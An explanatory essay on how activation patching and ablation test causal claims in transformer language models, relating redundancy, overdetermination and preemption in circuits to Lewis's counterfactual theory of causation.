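# Can an absence cause a model's behavior? Omission, redundancy and causal explanation in neural networks

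## What it means to say that a model relies on a feature

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it turns its input into its output. Many of their findings take the form "the model relies on X". X may be a component, meaning any part of the network whose output researchers can read and replace, or a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. For example, a language model might rely on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural when it produces the verb. To test such a claim, researchers usually remove or swap X, run the network again and check whether the output changes.

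This is a counterfactual test of causation, because it depends on what would have happened without the supposed cause. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote of a cause and its effect in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Philosophers have since identified situations in which the test gives the wrong answer, and at least some of them occur in trained networks.

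*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and for the property of the input that it encodes. With "managers", for example, the feature could be the plural ending in the prompt or the pattern of numbers in the network that encodes plurality. Deleting the ending and deleting the pattern are different experiments and may give different results, so we need to settle which sense we mean before starting the test.

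### A transformer as a causal graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP consists of many simple units called neurons and processes each position separately.

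The blocks do not hand their results directly to one another. Each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later block takes its input from that sum. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream at any point is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

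- stream after attention = stream + attention(stream)
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits. A logit is the score for one possible next token before the model converts the scores into probabilities. For the verb after "The manager", researchers usually track the difference between the logits for "is" and "are".

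This structure can be drawn as a causal graph in which each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one component to another wherever the second takes in what the first has added to the stream. The graph has no loops because information only flows from earlier layers to later ones. A head in an early layer can therefore affect the output along a very large number of routes, either directly through the stream to the logits or through any combination of later heads and neurons.

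### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A graph shows what depends on what. A structural causal model also says how. It consists of a set of variables, a starting value for each input variable, and one equation for every other variable that gives its value in terms of the variables it directly depends on. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives a small example with three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1:

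- X = 1
- Y := 1 − X
- Z := max(X, Y)

X can stand for the main light being on, Y for an emergency lamp that comes on only when the main light is off, and Z for the room being lit. When X is 1, Y is 0 and Z is 1.

An intervention, written with the operator "do", forces a variable to a chosen value. It replaces that variable's own equation with the value and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, do(Y = 1) means switching on the emergency lamp by hand. X stays at 1, because this does not put out the main light. The equations use ":=" because they run in one direction only. If Y = 1 − X were ordinary algebra, setting Y to 1 would give X = 0. Under do(X = 0), Y becomes 1 and Z stays at 1. Only do(X = 0, Y = 0) brings Z down to 0.

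A transformer is a structural causal model with many more variables. Intervening on an attention head replaces the equation that computes its output with a fixed list of numbers, and the unchanged equations then determine everything downstream. This is different from observing that the head's output correlates with some behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then that layer contains information about refusal. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

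### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the most common way to carry out such an intervention. It replaces a component's output in one run with the same component's output from a run on another input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with the prompts "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". The procedure for a single attention head is as follows.

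1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Let all later components compute as usual.
4. Record the logit difference again and compare it with the one from step 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is +3 on "The manager" and −3 on "The managers", and that the patched run gives −1. Swapping this head moved the difference by 4 of the 6 points that separate the two prompts, and the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a singular noun. The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other component of interest.

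Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did this for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, using longer sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference. Its output pointed one way along a single direction for singular subjects and the opposite way for plural ones. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to that signal, promoting plural verbs when its value was positive and singular verbs when it was negative. When they extracted the direction from English sentences only and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model predicted plural verbs after singular subjects. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the model's predictions and isn't merely correlated with the right answer. In a second model, Gemma 2 2B, the same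 kind of intervention shrank the Spanish logit differences considerably but completely reversed only the plural predictions.

The choice of what to measure already shapes the claim. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in 29 languages and scored each head in two ways. One score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch recovers:

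recovery = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Here "clean" is the prompt whose verb form the researchers want to restore, and "corrupted" is its counterpart. The other score is the rise in the logit of the wanted verb, which is meaningful even for Chinese, where verbs don't change with the subject. A head can do well on this second score by helping to predict the verb in general, without contributing to agreement. Similarity between the languages that conjugate their verbs was higher and steadier on the first score. Anyone who claims that a model relies on a head for agreement should therefore specify which score the claim is based on.

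Ablation is less specific than patching. It replaces a component's output with a value that does not carry its usual information, typically zero or the component's average over many texts, and the choice of value matters a good deal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference between the two methods with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt carry several facts at once: the text is English, it concerns a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if the component matters for any of these facts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patching therefore finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. With a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, a component that determines only that the answer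 is a country gives the same output on both, so patching it has no effect.

Patching can be done in two directions. In noising, researchers copy values from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks the behavior, as in the manager example above, where "The manager" was the clean prompt. In denoising, they copy clean values into the corrupted run and see what restores the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as finding activations "necessary to maintain" the behavior and denoising as finding those "sufficient to restore" it. Similar terms have since appeared in software. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analyzing the models that score other models' answers, lists noising as a measure of "necessity", denoising as a measure of "sufficiency", and zero ablation as a third mode that measures the effect of removing a component.

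Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the embeddings or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds every part. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt. Denoising the neuron restores everything, because its saved value already includes the effects of the earlier parts. Someone who ran only this last experiment would conclude that the neuron was the whole mechanism. Whether a part is necessary or sufficient therefore always depends on the pair of prompts and on the state of the rest of the network during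 the run.

### Lewis's definition and what an ablation tests

The philosopher David Lewis gave the counterfactual idea its standard form in *Causation* (1973). He says that, for two distinct possible events c and e, e depends causally on c if and only if e would have occurred if c had occurred, and e would not have occurred if c had not occurred. When both events did in fact occur, the first condition holds automatically, so e depends causally on c if and only if the second does too. On Lewis's account, the second condition holds if some situation in which neither event occurs is closer to what actually happened than any situation in which e occurs without c.

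A single ablation tests the second condition. Let c be the event that a certain head gave the output it did on "The manager", and let e be the event that the model scored "is" above "are". Both events happened. The researcher now prevents c, changes nothing else directly, and uses the model's equations to compute whether e still happens. If the model now scores "are" above "is", e depended on c.

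Two conditions in the definition also apply to networks. First, the cause and effect must be distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing a name: you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of doing so. Similarly, an attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the fact that it changes when one head's output changes is not a causal finding. Second, the counterfactual must hold the past fixed. When we suppose that c had been missing, we may not infer that its causes were missing too and then trace further consequences from their absence. Patching meets this condition because an intervention in layer 13 leaves all earlier layers unchanged.

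Lewis held that dependence between actual events is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so he defined a cause as the start of a chain of dependences. If ablating a component changes a model's output, then the component was a cause of the original output, at least relative to the value the researcher put in its place. If the output stays the same, the test has found no dependence, but the component may still have been a cause.

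Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only one number the second time, knows every equation that connects that number to the output, and can set any variable to any value, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it in the same week. Mueller considers these advantages the main reason to keep using counterfactual methods despite their faults, since much of the dissatisfaction with them in other fields comes from the difficulty of observing counterfactuals.

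Joshi and colleagues sound much less confident, writing that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because some of these claims are easier to check than others. A researcher can find out what the logits would have been had a head's output been zero by running the model once more with that output set to zero. But to find out what the model would have done had it not represented the subject as singular, the researcher must first know which change to the activations would remove that representation and alter nothing else. Even full access to the model's equations does not provide this knowledge. It is therefore easier to establish that the model relies on a particular head than that it relies on the subject's number as encoded in that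 head.

### Three readings of "relies on"

Even with a perfect experiment in hand, "the model relies on X" can mean at least three things.

The first is that X caused this output on this prompt. Philosophers call this actual or token causation, the kind Lewis set out to analyze.

The second is that X affects outputs across some set of inputs. Most published patching results support a claim of this kind. Gidi and colleagues average each head's score over 50 prompts for each grammatical contrast, using only prompts on which the model already produced the right verb form. In statistics, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) similarly defines a model's reliance on an input variable as its expected error when that variable's values are switched between cases, divided by its ordinary expected error. A value of 2 means that switching the values doubles the error, and a value of 1 means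 that the model does not rely on the variable.

The third reading is that the model would fail without X. An engineer wants to know whether this is true before deleting a component. Unlike the other two readings, this one depends on a standard of failure.

A toy model shows how much the three can differ. Suppose its preference for "is" over "are" equals 1 + h, where h is the output of a single attention head. After a singular subject, h is 0, so the preference is +1 and the model writes "is". After a plural subject, h is −3, so the preference is −2 and the model writes "are". The model is always right. If we ablate the head by setting h to 0 and test the model on 100 sentences, 90 with singular subjects and 10 with plural ones, the preference is +1 in every sentence.

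| Reading | Question | Result of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| This output | Did the head cause the verb on this prompt? | No dependence on "The manager"; the verb flips on "The managers" |
| Across inputs | Does the head affect verbs in this set? | Yes: 10 of 100 verbs change |
| Failure | Would the model fail without the head? | Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%; on plural subjects it falls to zero |

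Someone who wants a usable text generator might shrug at 90%. A linguist would say that the model can no longer do agreement at all, since it now writes "is" whatever the subject. Both are looking at the same numbers. Changing the mix of sentences would change the second and third rows but could not touch the first, which concerns one prompt at a time. (The method of removal matters here too. If one scrambles the subject's number between sentences instead of silencing the head, 9 singular sentences and 9 plural ones can be expected to end up with the wrong verb, 18 errors in place of 10.)

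Confusing these readings leads to mistakes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) separates the first two by noting that a genuine cause in general can be inactive in a particular case, as the head in the toy model is on "The manager". It is just as easy to make the mistake in the other direction, because large effects of opposite sign on individual prompts can average out to nearly zero. Lewis noticed that the general statements are themselves ambiguous. "Events of kind C cause events of kind E" can mean that some C causes some E, that every E has a C among its causes, or that every C causes some E. For the toy head and the verb, the first is true and the second is false.

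On any of the readings, seeing no change after removing X does not establish that X was doing nothing. If two heads each supply enough evidence for the right verb, removing either one leaves the verb in place, although together they produced it. A backup component can also hide the main component's contribution by starting to contribute only when the main one stops, like the emergency lamp in the three-variable model. Absences raise another difficulty. The toy head's zero output on "The manager" is what lets "is" stand, but setting the head to zero when it is already at zero changes nothing, so this test cannot show whether the zero output was a cause.

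## Two sufficient causes at once

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either one would have shattered it alone. The shattering doesn't depend counterfactually on either throw, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Nor does a chain of dependence connect either throw to the shattering, because either rock could have vanished at any point in its flight and the other would still have broken the bottle. If causation were nothing more than dependence, neither rock would have caused the bottle to break.

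Overdetermination occurs when two or more causes operate together and each would have been enough alone. Some philosophers use the word more widely, but *Causation As Influence* (Lewis 2000) limits it to symmetrical cases, in which nothing favors one candidate cause over another. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it before Billy's arrives, the case is not symmetrical, because Billy's throw is only a backup.

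### The OR gate

The two rocks have the structure of an OR gate, a unit that outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Many units in a network do neither and simply add their inputs up. With two inputs, A and B, there are four possible situations:

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
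| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let the top row be the clean run and the bottom row the corrupted run. Noising one input moves us from the top row to a middle row. The OR output stays the same, so noising detects neither input. Denoising one input moves us from the bottom row to a middle row, which changes the OR output from 0 to 1, so denoising detects both inputs. For AND, noising detects both inputs and denoising detects neither. Under addition, every step changes the output by 1, so both procedures detect both inputs.

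Heimersheim and Nanda conclude from these gates that denoising is the better tool where components work in parallel. But *reward-lens* uses noising by default, so a user who keeps that setting will see an effect of zero for each input of an OR gate.

### A unit near its ceiling

Causes can be redundant in a real network even though its components rarely behave like switches. Mueller brought the problem into interpretability under its philosophical name and concluded that a search that removes components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In Mueller's example, two neurons both excite a third unit, and either one alone brings it close to its maximum.

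Removing neurons one at a time can badly understate their joint effect, as an invented example shows. Let the unit's activation be σ(8a + 8b − 4), where a and b are 1 when the two neurons fire and 0 when they don't. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The activation is 0.99999 with both neurons firing, 0.982 with one, and 0.018 with neither. Removing either neuron therefore lowers the activation by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.982. If the unit adds five times its activation to the logit difference, that difference falls by 0.09 and 4.91 respectively. The effects of the two single removals add up to less than 4% of the effect of removing both.

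Methods that estimate effects from the gradient (the slope of the output at its present value) do even worse. The curve is almost flat near the ceiling, so their estimate of the loss from removing one neuron is about 0.00005, several hundred times less than the true loss.

The two neurons can have different functions. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both feeding a unit that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, both may fire every time, so ablating either one alone doesn't reveal its effect. A more varied set would include prompts on which only one of them fires. Mueller also recommends injecting a high activation into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones. Injection serves the same purpose as denoising but doesn't require a matched pair of prompts.

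Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The indirect evidence was that engineers can prune or compress many networks with little loss of performance, which suggests a good deal of duplication. Mueller also granted that when several components push toward the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But Mueller argued that networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. If so, researchers who accept missing an occasional redundant cause to keep the search manageable would repeatedly overlook the same kinds of features.

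### Sorting the connections of GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for such structures in a trained model. They study edges, which are connections that carry one component's output into another, and classify the edges entering the same component as forming an AND, OR or ADDER gate.

They began with a toy transformer of one layer, in which two attention heads each output 1 and an activation function m combines them. It uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) the toy is an OR gate, and with m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) it is an AND gate. For the ADDER they set the second head's output to 1.5 and let m simply pass on the sum. On these toys they ran one example from each of three families of circuit-finding methods. Greedy search removes edges one after another and leaves each one out if the output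 barely changes. Linear estimation approximates every edge's effect from the gradient. The third family learns a mask over all the edges that reproduces the output with as few of them as possible. Every method found both ADDER edges in either direction of patching, but on the other two gates the results differed:

| Method | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
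| Greedy search | one edge | both | both | one edge |
| Linear estimation | neither | both | both | neither |
| Learned mask | one edge | both | both | one edge |

When either of two edges, A or B, is enough to produce the output, greedy search keeps only one because it does not restore edges it has removed. If it removes A first, the output does not change, so it leaves A out. Removing B then makes the output collapse, so it keeps B. If it started with B, it would keep A. A learned mask also needs only one of the two edges, and which one it keeps depends on its starting values.

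A circuit that includes only one of the two edges into an OR gate can still be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's output perfectly. But it is not complete, because completeness requires that removing the circuit from the model destroy the behavior, and the other edge is enough to produce it. Someone who checks only faithfulness will therefore not notice the missing edge.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a standard task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They built one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labeled edges AND if they appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if they appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if they appeared in both. To check the labels, they removed either one or two edges of the same type from a receiving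 component, 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect.

They also matched each component to the job that earlier researchers had assigned it in this task. Almost all the OR edges into a component came from components that shared a job. For instance, several induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, fed the same later head. AND edges usually came from components with different jobs, such as one head that detects a repeated word and another that retrieves the word before it. We would expect this if OR edges carry interchangeable copies of one signal. In line with Mueller's concession, the ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

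### How much the labels owe to the test

Some of this agreement follows from how the labels are defined. An edge gets the OR label only if the noising search did not select it, so it is unsurprising that removing one such edge changes little. Removing two edges is more informative, because the definition of an AND edge does not guarantee that a second removal will add no damage. The match with the components' functions is also independent of the labels, though it comes from one task, one model and one search method.

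The labels also depend on the size researchers allow for each circuit. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, many additive edges drop out of it and are labeled AND. If it is much larger, additive edges are labeled OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues show this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140, and choose equal sizes as the best convention. The share of OR edges also varies with the search method. Greedy search finds roughly equal numbers of all three types, whereas the other methods find far fewer OR edges.

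A less obvious problem is that the labels depend on which prompt we call clean. Suppose two heads both detect a plural subject, and either is enough to make the model write "are". With "The managers" as the clean prompt, noising one head changes nothing and denoising one head restores "are", so the edges are OR edges. If "The manager" is the clean prompt instead, noising inserts one plural signal into it, which breaks "is", and denoising removes one plural signal from the other prompt, which doesn't restore "is". The same two edges are now AND edges. Both labels are correct, because writing "are" when there is at least one plural signal is the same rule as writing "is" when there are none. But for a symmetrical pair of prompts like this one, the claim that the model contains an OR gate is incomplete unless we specify which output the gate is for.

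Finally, some arrangements are not OR, AND or addition. One example is a unit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are on. Changing any one input has no effect when all three are on or all three are off, so noising and denoising one input at a time would both miss all three. Greedy search would find inputs but mislabel them. If it starts with the same input in both directions, it discards that input both times and keeps the other two in both circuits, which classifies them as ADDER edges.

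### Evidence from other models

A simple way to look for redundancy without gate labels is to compare the effect of removing several parts at once with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The joint effect is larger than the sum for an OR gate and smaller for an AND gate, because removing one input of an AND gate already has the full effect.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the pattern of an OR gate. The feed-forward units in its language model are built to perform readable logical operations, and one of them distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information, while ablating a whole block of units had a larger effect than the sum of the single-unit effects. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because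 training spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found the opposite pattern among the ten components most responsible for a model's inflated statements of confidence. Removing all ten together had a much larger effect than removing any one, but a markedly smaller effect than the sum of the individual effects. Two sufficient causes would have produced a joint effect above the sum. A joint effect below it suggests that the components depend on one another, or that the measure could not fall much further.

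Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, that the different circuits they found for the same task are all active in normal operation, rather than being backups that switch on after damage. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the Mary-and-John task when every other connection is set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, solved the task every time but shared only 96 edges. After 20 searches, only 11 edges were common to all the circuits. The same approach gave similar results in another small model, Pythia-160M, though with lower accuracy.

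That would be widespread overdetermination, but the paper's own figures don't quite fit. If either circuit were sufficient within the working model, the model should still perform the task after losing the smaller one, since 1,193 of the larger circuit's edges would remain. Instead, its accuracy dropped to 46%, about what guessing would achieve. Either the 96 shared edges are indispensable, or a circuit that works when everything else is switched off no longer works when the rest of a damaged model is running. The failure is partly by design, because the search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. The experiment establishes that many different circuits are sufficient in isolation, but overdetermination of the kind in the simultaneous-rocks example requires that each would have been sufficient in the actual circumstances.

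A smaller result from the same paper comes closer. Three edges lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed any one of them from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above. When they removed any two, it fell to between 31% and 32%, and removing the third made no further difference. This is the two-out-of-three pattern, in which removing one edge from the full model, or restoring one when all three are gone, shows no effect. The result is puzzling because the three edges form a single path, which any cut should break. Accuracy may not capture the full effect, since a single cut could have greatly narrowed the model's preference for the right name without reversing it.

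*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, provides the strongest evidence against widespread duplication. The study found a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behavior in each of four models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. It then deleted the circuit's edges and searched again, but the best replacement reproduced less than 0.05% of the behavior. If a second sufficient circuit had existed, it should have been easy to see once the first was no longer masking it. A complete spare circuit therefore seems unlikely in these models. Partial redundancy is still possible, because the deleted edges may have included some that every route needs.

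### Which input was the cause?

Suppose we have found a genuine OR gate with both inputs on. Philosophers have offered several verdicts on such cases, and we can apply each to the gate.

One option is to say that only the pair is a cause. If we set both inputs to 0, the output disappears, so the pair passes the counterfactual test that each input fails alone. We have to ask for the smallest set that passes, since otherwise A and B plus any idle component would also count as a cause. This experiment is well defined but needs many runs, because GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million trios. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) imposes a related requirement that, on any given input, it should be possible to ablate the parts an explanation calls unimportant in any combination without changing the output. There are too many combinations to run,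 so the method samples them at random. The requirement rules out calling both inputs of an OR gate unimportant, but it allows calling A important and B unimportant, because every set that contains A is sufficient for the output.

Another option is to count each input as a cause, as regularity theories of causation do. On these theories, as Collins summarizes them in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, a cause belongs to some minimal set of actual events that together suffice, given the laws of nature, for the effect. On the OR gate, A and B each form such a set alone. Andreas and Guenther (2022) get overdetermination right in a similar way, by removing the information about whether the effect occurs and asking whether the cause then brings it about. Denoising is the nearest laboratory equivalent, although it starts from a run in which the effect is absent, not merely unknown. Holding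 B at 0 while testing A also gives the verdict that A is a cause. A simple sufficiency test is reasonable for ties but wrong for backups because, as Lewis notes, it also counts Billy's rock as a cause when the rock arrives too late to touch the bottle.

Lewis thought there was no clear verdict. We may want to say that each throw was a cause, or that only the combination was, and since our judgments waver, he set such cases aside as tests of a theory. But he ruled out saying that one throw was a cause and the other was not. Greedy search and learned masks give that kind of answer when they use noising. The circuit diagram includes one component, say A, and omits the other, B, because of the order of the search or the starting values of the mask. An engineer can't set the case aside as Lewis did, because she still needs to know what will happen if she deletes A.

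The last reply is that the bottle would have broken differently if only one rock had hit it. A crude version treats the shattering as so fragile that any change in its time or manner would have made it a different event. Collins objects that we ordinarily consider a postponed seminar the same seminar, and that if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, this view would make the victim's pudding a cause of his death.

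Lewis's theory of causation as influence keeps the insight but drops the claim about which events are identical. An alteration of an event is a slightly different way or time in which it might have happened, or its not happening at all. C influences E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from each other. C causes E if a chain of such influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the glass would have broken differently, and the same holds for Billy, so both throws are causes. Influence also comes in degrees, so Lewis could dismiss a distant planet's gravitational effect on the rocks as negligible, much as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust.

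This reply fails on a strict OR gate. With B fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever we do to A, so A has no influence, and by the same reasoning neither does B. In *Causation, Influence, and Effluence*, Jonathan Schaffer argues more generally that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one of his cases, Pam presses a button and Vic is electrocuted. It seems obvious that Pam did it, whether or not pressing the button a little differently would have made any difference to Vic. The more a mechanism resembles a switch, the fewer changes to the cause will change the effect.

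### Logits, ceilings and cutoffs

The theory of influence suits language models because logits, unlike switches, vary by degree. Components add to the residual stream, so the logit difference is close to a running total of their contributions. A head that isn't needed for "is" to win may still have raised the lead of "is" from 3 to 5, and removing the head will show this. Interpretability researchers can also run an experiment that Lewis only imagined, setting the head's output to a hundred slightly different values and measuring how the lead changes.

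For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that two heads each add 5 to the right answer's logit lead, which would otherwise be 0. The right answer then has a probability of 0.99995 with both heads, 0.993 with one, and 0.5 with neither. In probabilities, this looks like an OR gate, since removing one head lowers the probability by less than a percentage point and removing both lowers it by 50. In logits, the two effects add, giving a lead of 5 with one head and 10 with both.

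Changing the measure can't help when the ceiling is inside the model. In the earlier example of two neurons driving a third unit, the signal flattens before it reaches the logits, so removing either neuron alone shifts the logit difference by only 0.09. That is still influence, but circuit-finding methods usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.5 would discard both neurons. Mueller makes this point against the suggestion that overdetermination is a problem only for all-or-nothing notions of causation. Researchers start with continuous effects, but the problem returns when they sort components into those that belong to the circuit and those that don't.

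The model's answer is itself set by a cutoff, because the model gives the answer with the higher logit, however small the margin. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied the consequences in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which the models correctly answered with "Scar". Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". Across a range of such questions, patching 12 selected neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the preference.

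In the logits, though, the neurons mostly just added up. A scaled sum of their single effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed noticeably from addition. The apparent OR gates arose largely because additive effects met a threshold. Imagine two groups of neurons, each of which lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 4. If the lead is 3, either group is sufficient and we have an OR gate for "Simba". If the lead is 6, only both together will do and we have an AND gate, although the neurons are doing exactly the same thing. Yavuz's results point the same way: separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.)

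We can't infer from these experiments how rare true redundancy is, because Yavuz selected neurons largely by the effect of patching each one alone. If two neurons had each been enough to sustain "Scar", patching either one alone would have changed nothing, so neither would likely have been among the 12.

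## Backup components that take over

In preemption, one cause produces an effect and thereby stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins, A and B, who both take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, having seen A pull the trigger, doesn't shoot.

Unlike in the case of the simultaneous rocks, it is clear here which action was a cause: A killed the dictator and B did not. The counterfactual test still fails, because B would have fired if A hadn't, so the death doesn't depend on A's action. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, models a poisoning version of the case with the same three equations as the emergency lamp. The assassin's poisoning corresponds to the main light, the backup's poisoning to the lamp, and the victim's death to the lit room.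 If we prevent only the assassin's poisoning, the backup poisons the victim instead, so the victim survives only if we prevent both.

### Lewis's chain of dependences

Lewis's solution was to look at the events between the cause and the effect. A's bullet would not have been in the air if A had not taken aim. By the time it is in the air, B has already decided not to shoot, so if the bullet had vanished, the dictator would have lived. The bullet therefore depends on A's aim and the death depends on the bullet, although the death does not depend on A's aim. No such chain leads from B to the death.

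Lewis's *Causation* answers that without the intermediate event, the original cause would still have been there to hold back the backup, but would somehow have failed to produce that event. One might object that if the bullet had been missing, A could not have fired, so B would have. This objection infers the absence of a cause from the absence of its effect, which the rule about holding the past fixed forbids.

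In a network, we can remove a component's contribution without triggering its backup. Suppose a head in layer 9 promotes the right name, and a head in layer 11 does the same only when the layer-9 head hasn't. If we ablate the layer-9 head, the layer-11 head takes over and the output stays the same. If we instead let the layer-11 head read the layer-9 head's contribution, then delete that contribution just before the logits, the layer-11 head stays inactive and the right name loses its lead. This experiment shows that the layer-9 head was a cause of the output, which ordinary ablation misses.

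Lewis's solution works only if causation is transitive, meaning that if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. Otherwise the two links would not imply that A's aim caused the death. Lewis makes causation transitive by definition, since he counts the start of any chain of dependences as a cause of its end.

Even so, the chain handles only early preemption, in which something cuts off the backup before the effect occurs. In late preemption, the effect cuts off the backup, as when Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives. As Collins explains, the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of Suzy's throw, because if her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle. The network equivalent is a backup that always sends its signal, plus a unit near the output that blocks this signal whenever the primary one is present. The backup signal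 gets through no matter how late we delete the primary one.

Lewis tried to solve this problem twice. In 1986 he proposed that the shattering "quasi-depends" on Suzy's throw, because if she had made an identical throw with Billy absent, the shattering would plainly have depended on it. We can do the same in a network by removing the backup and then testing the primary. His later theory of influence also correctly counts Suzy's throw as the cause, because small changes to her throw alter the shattering and small changes to Billy's do not. But Collins points out that this theory fails if the backup would have produced the effect at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way.

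### Dependence that does not carry through

A well-known objection to transitivity comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. If causation is transitive, the boulder caused the hiker's survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

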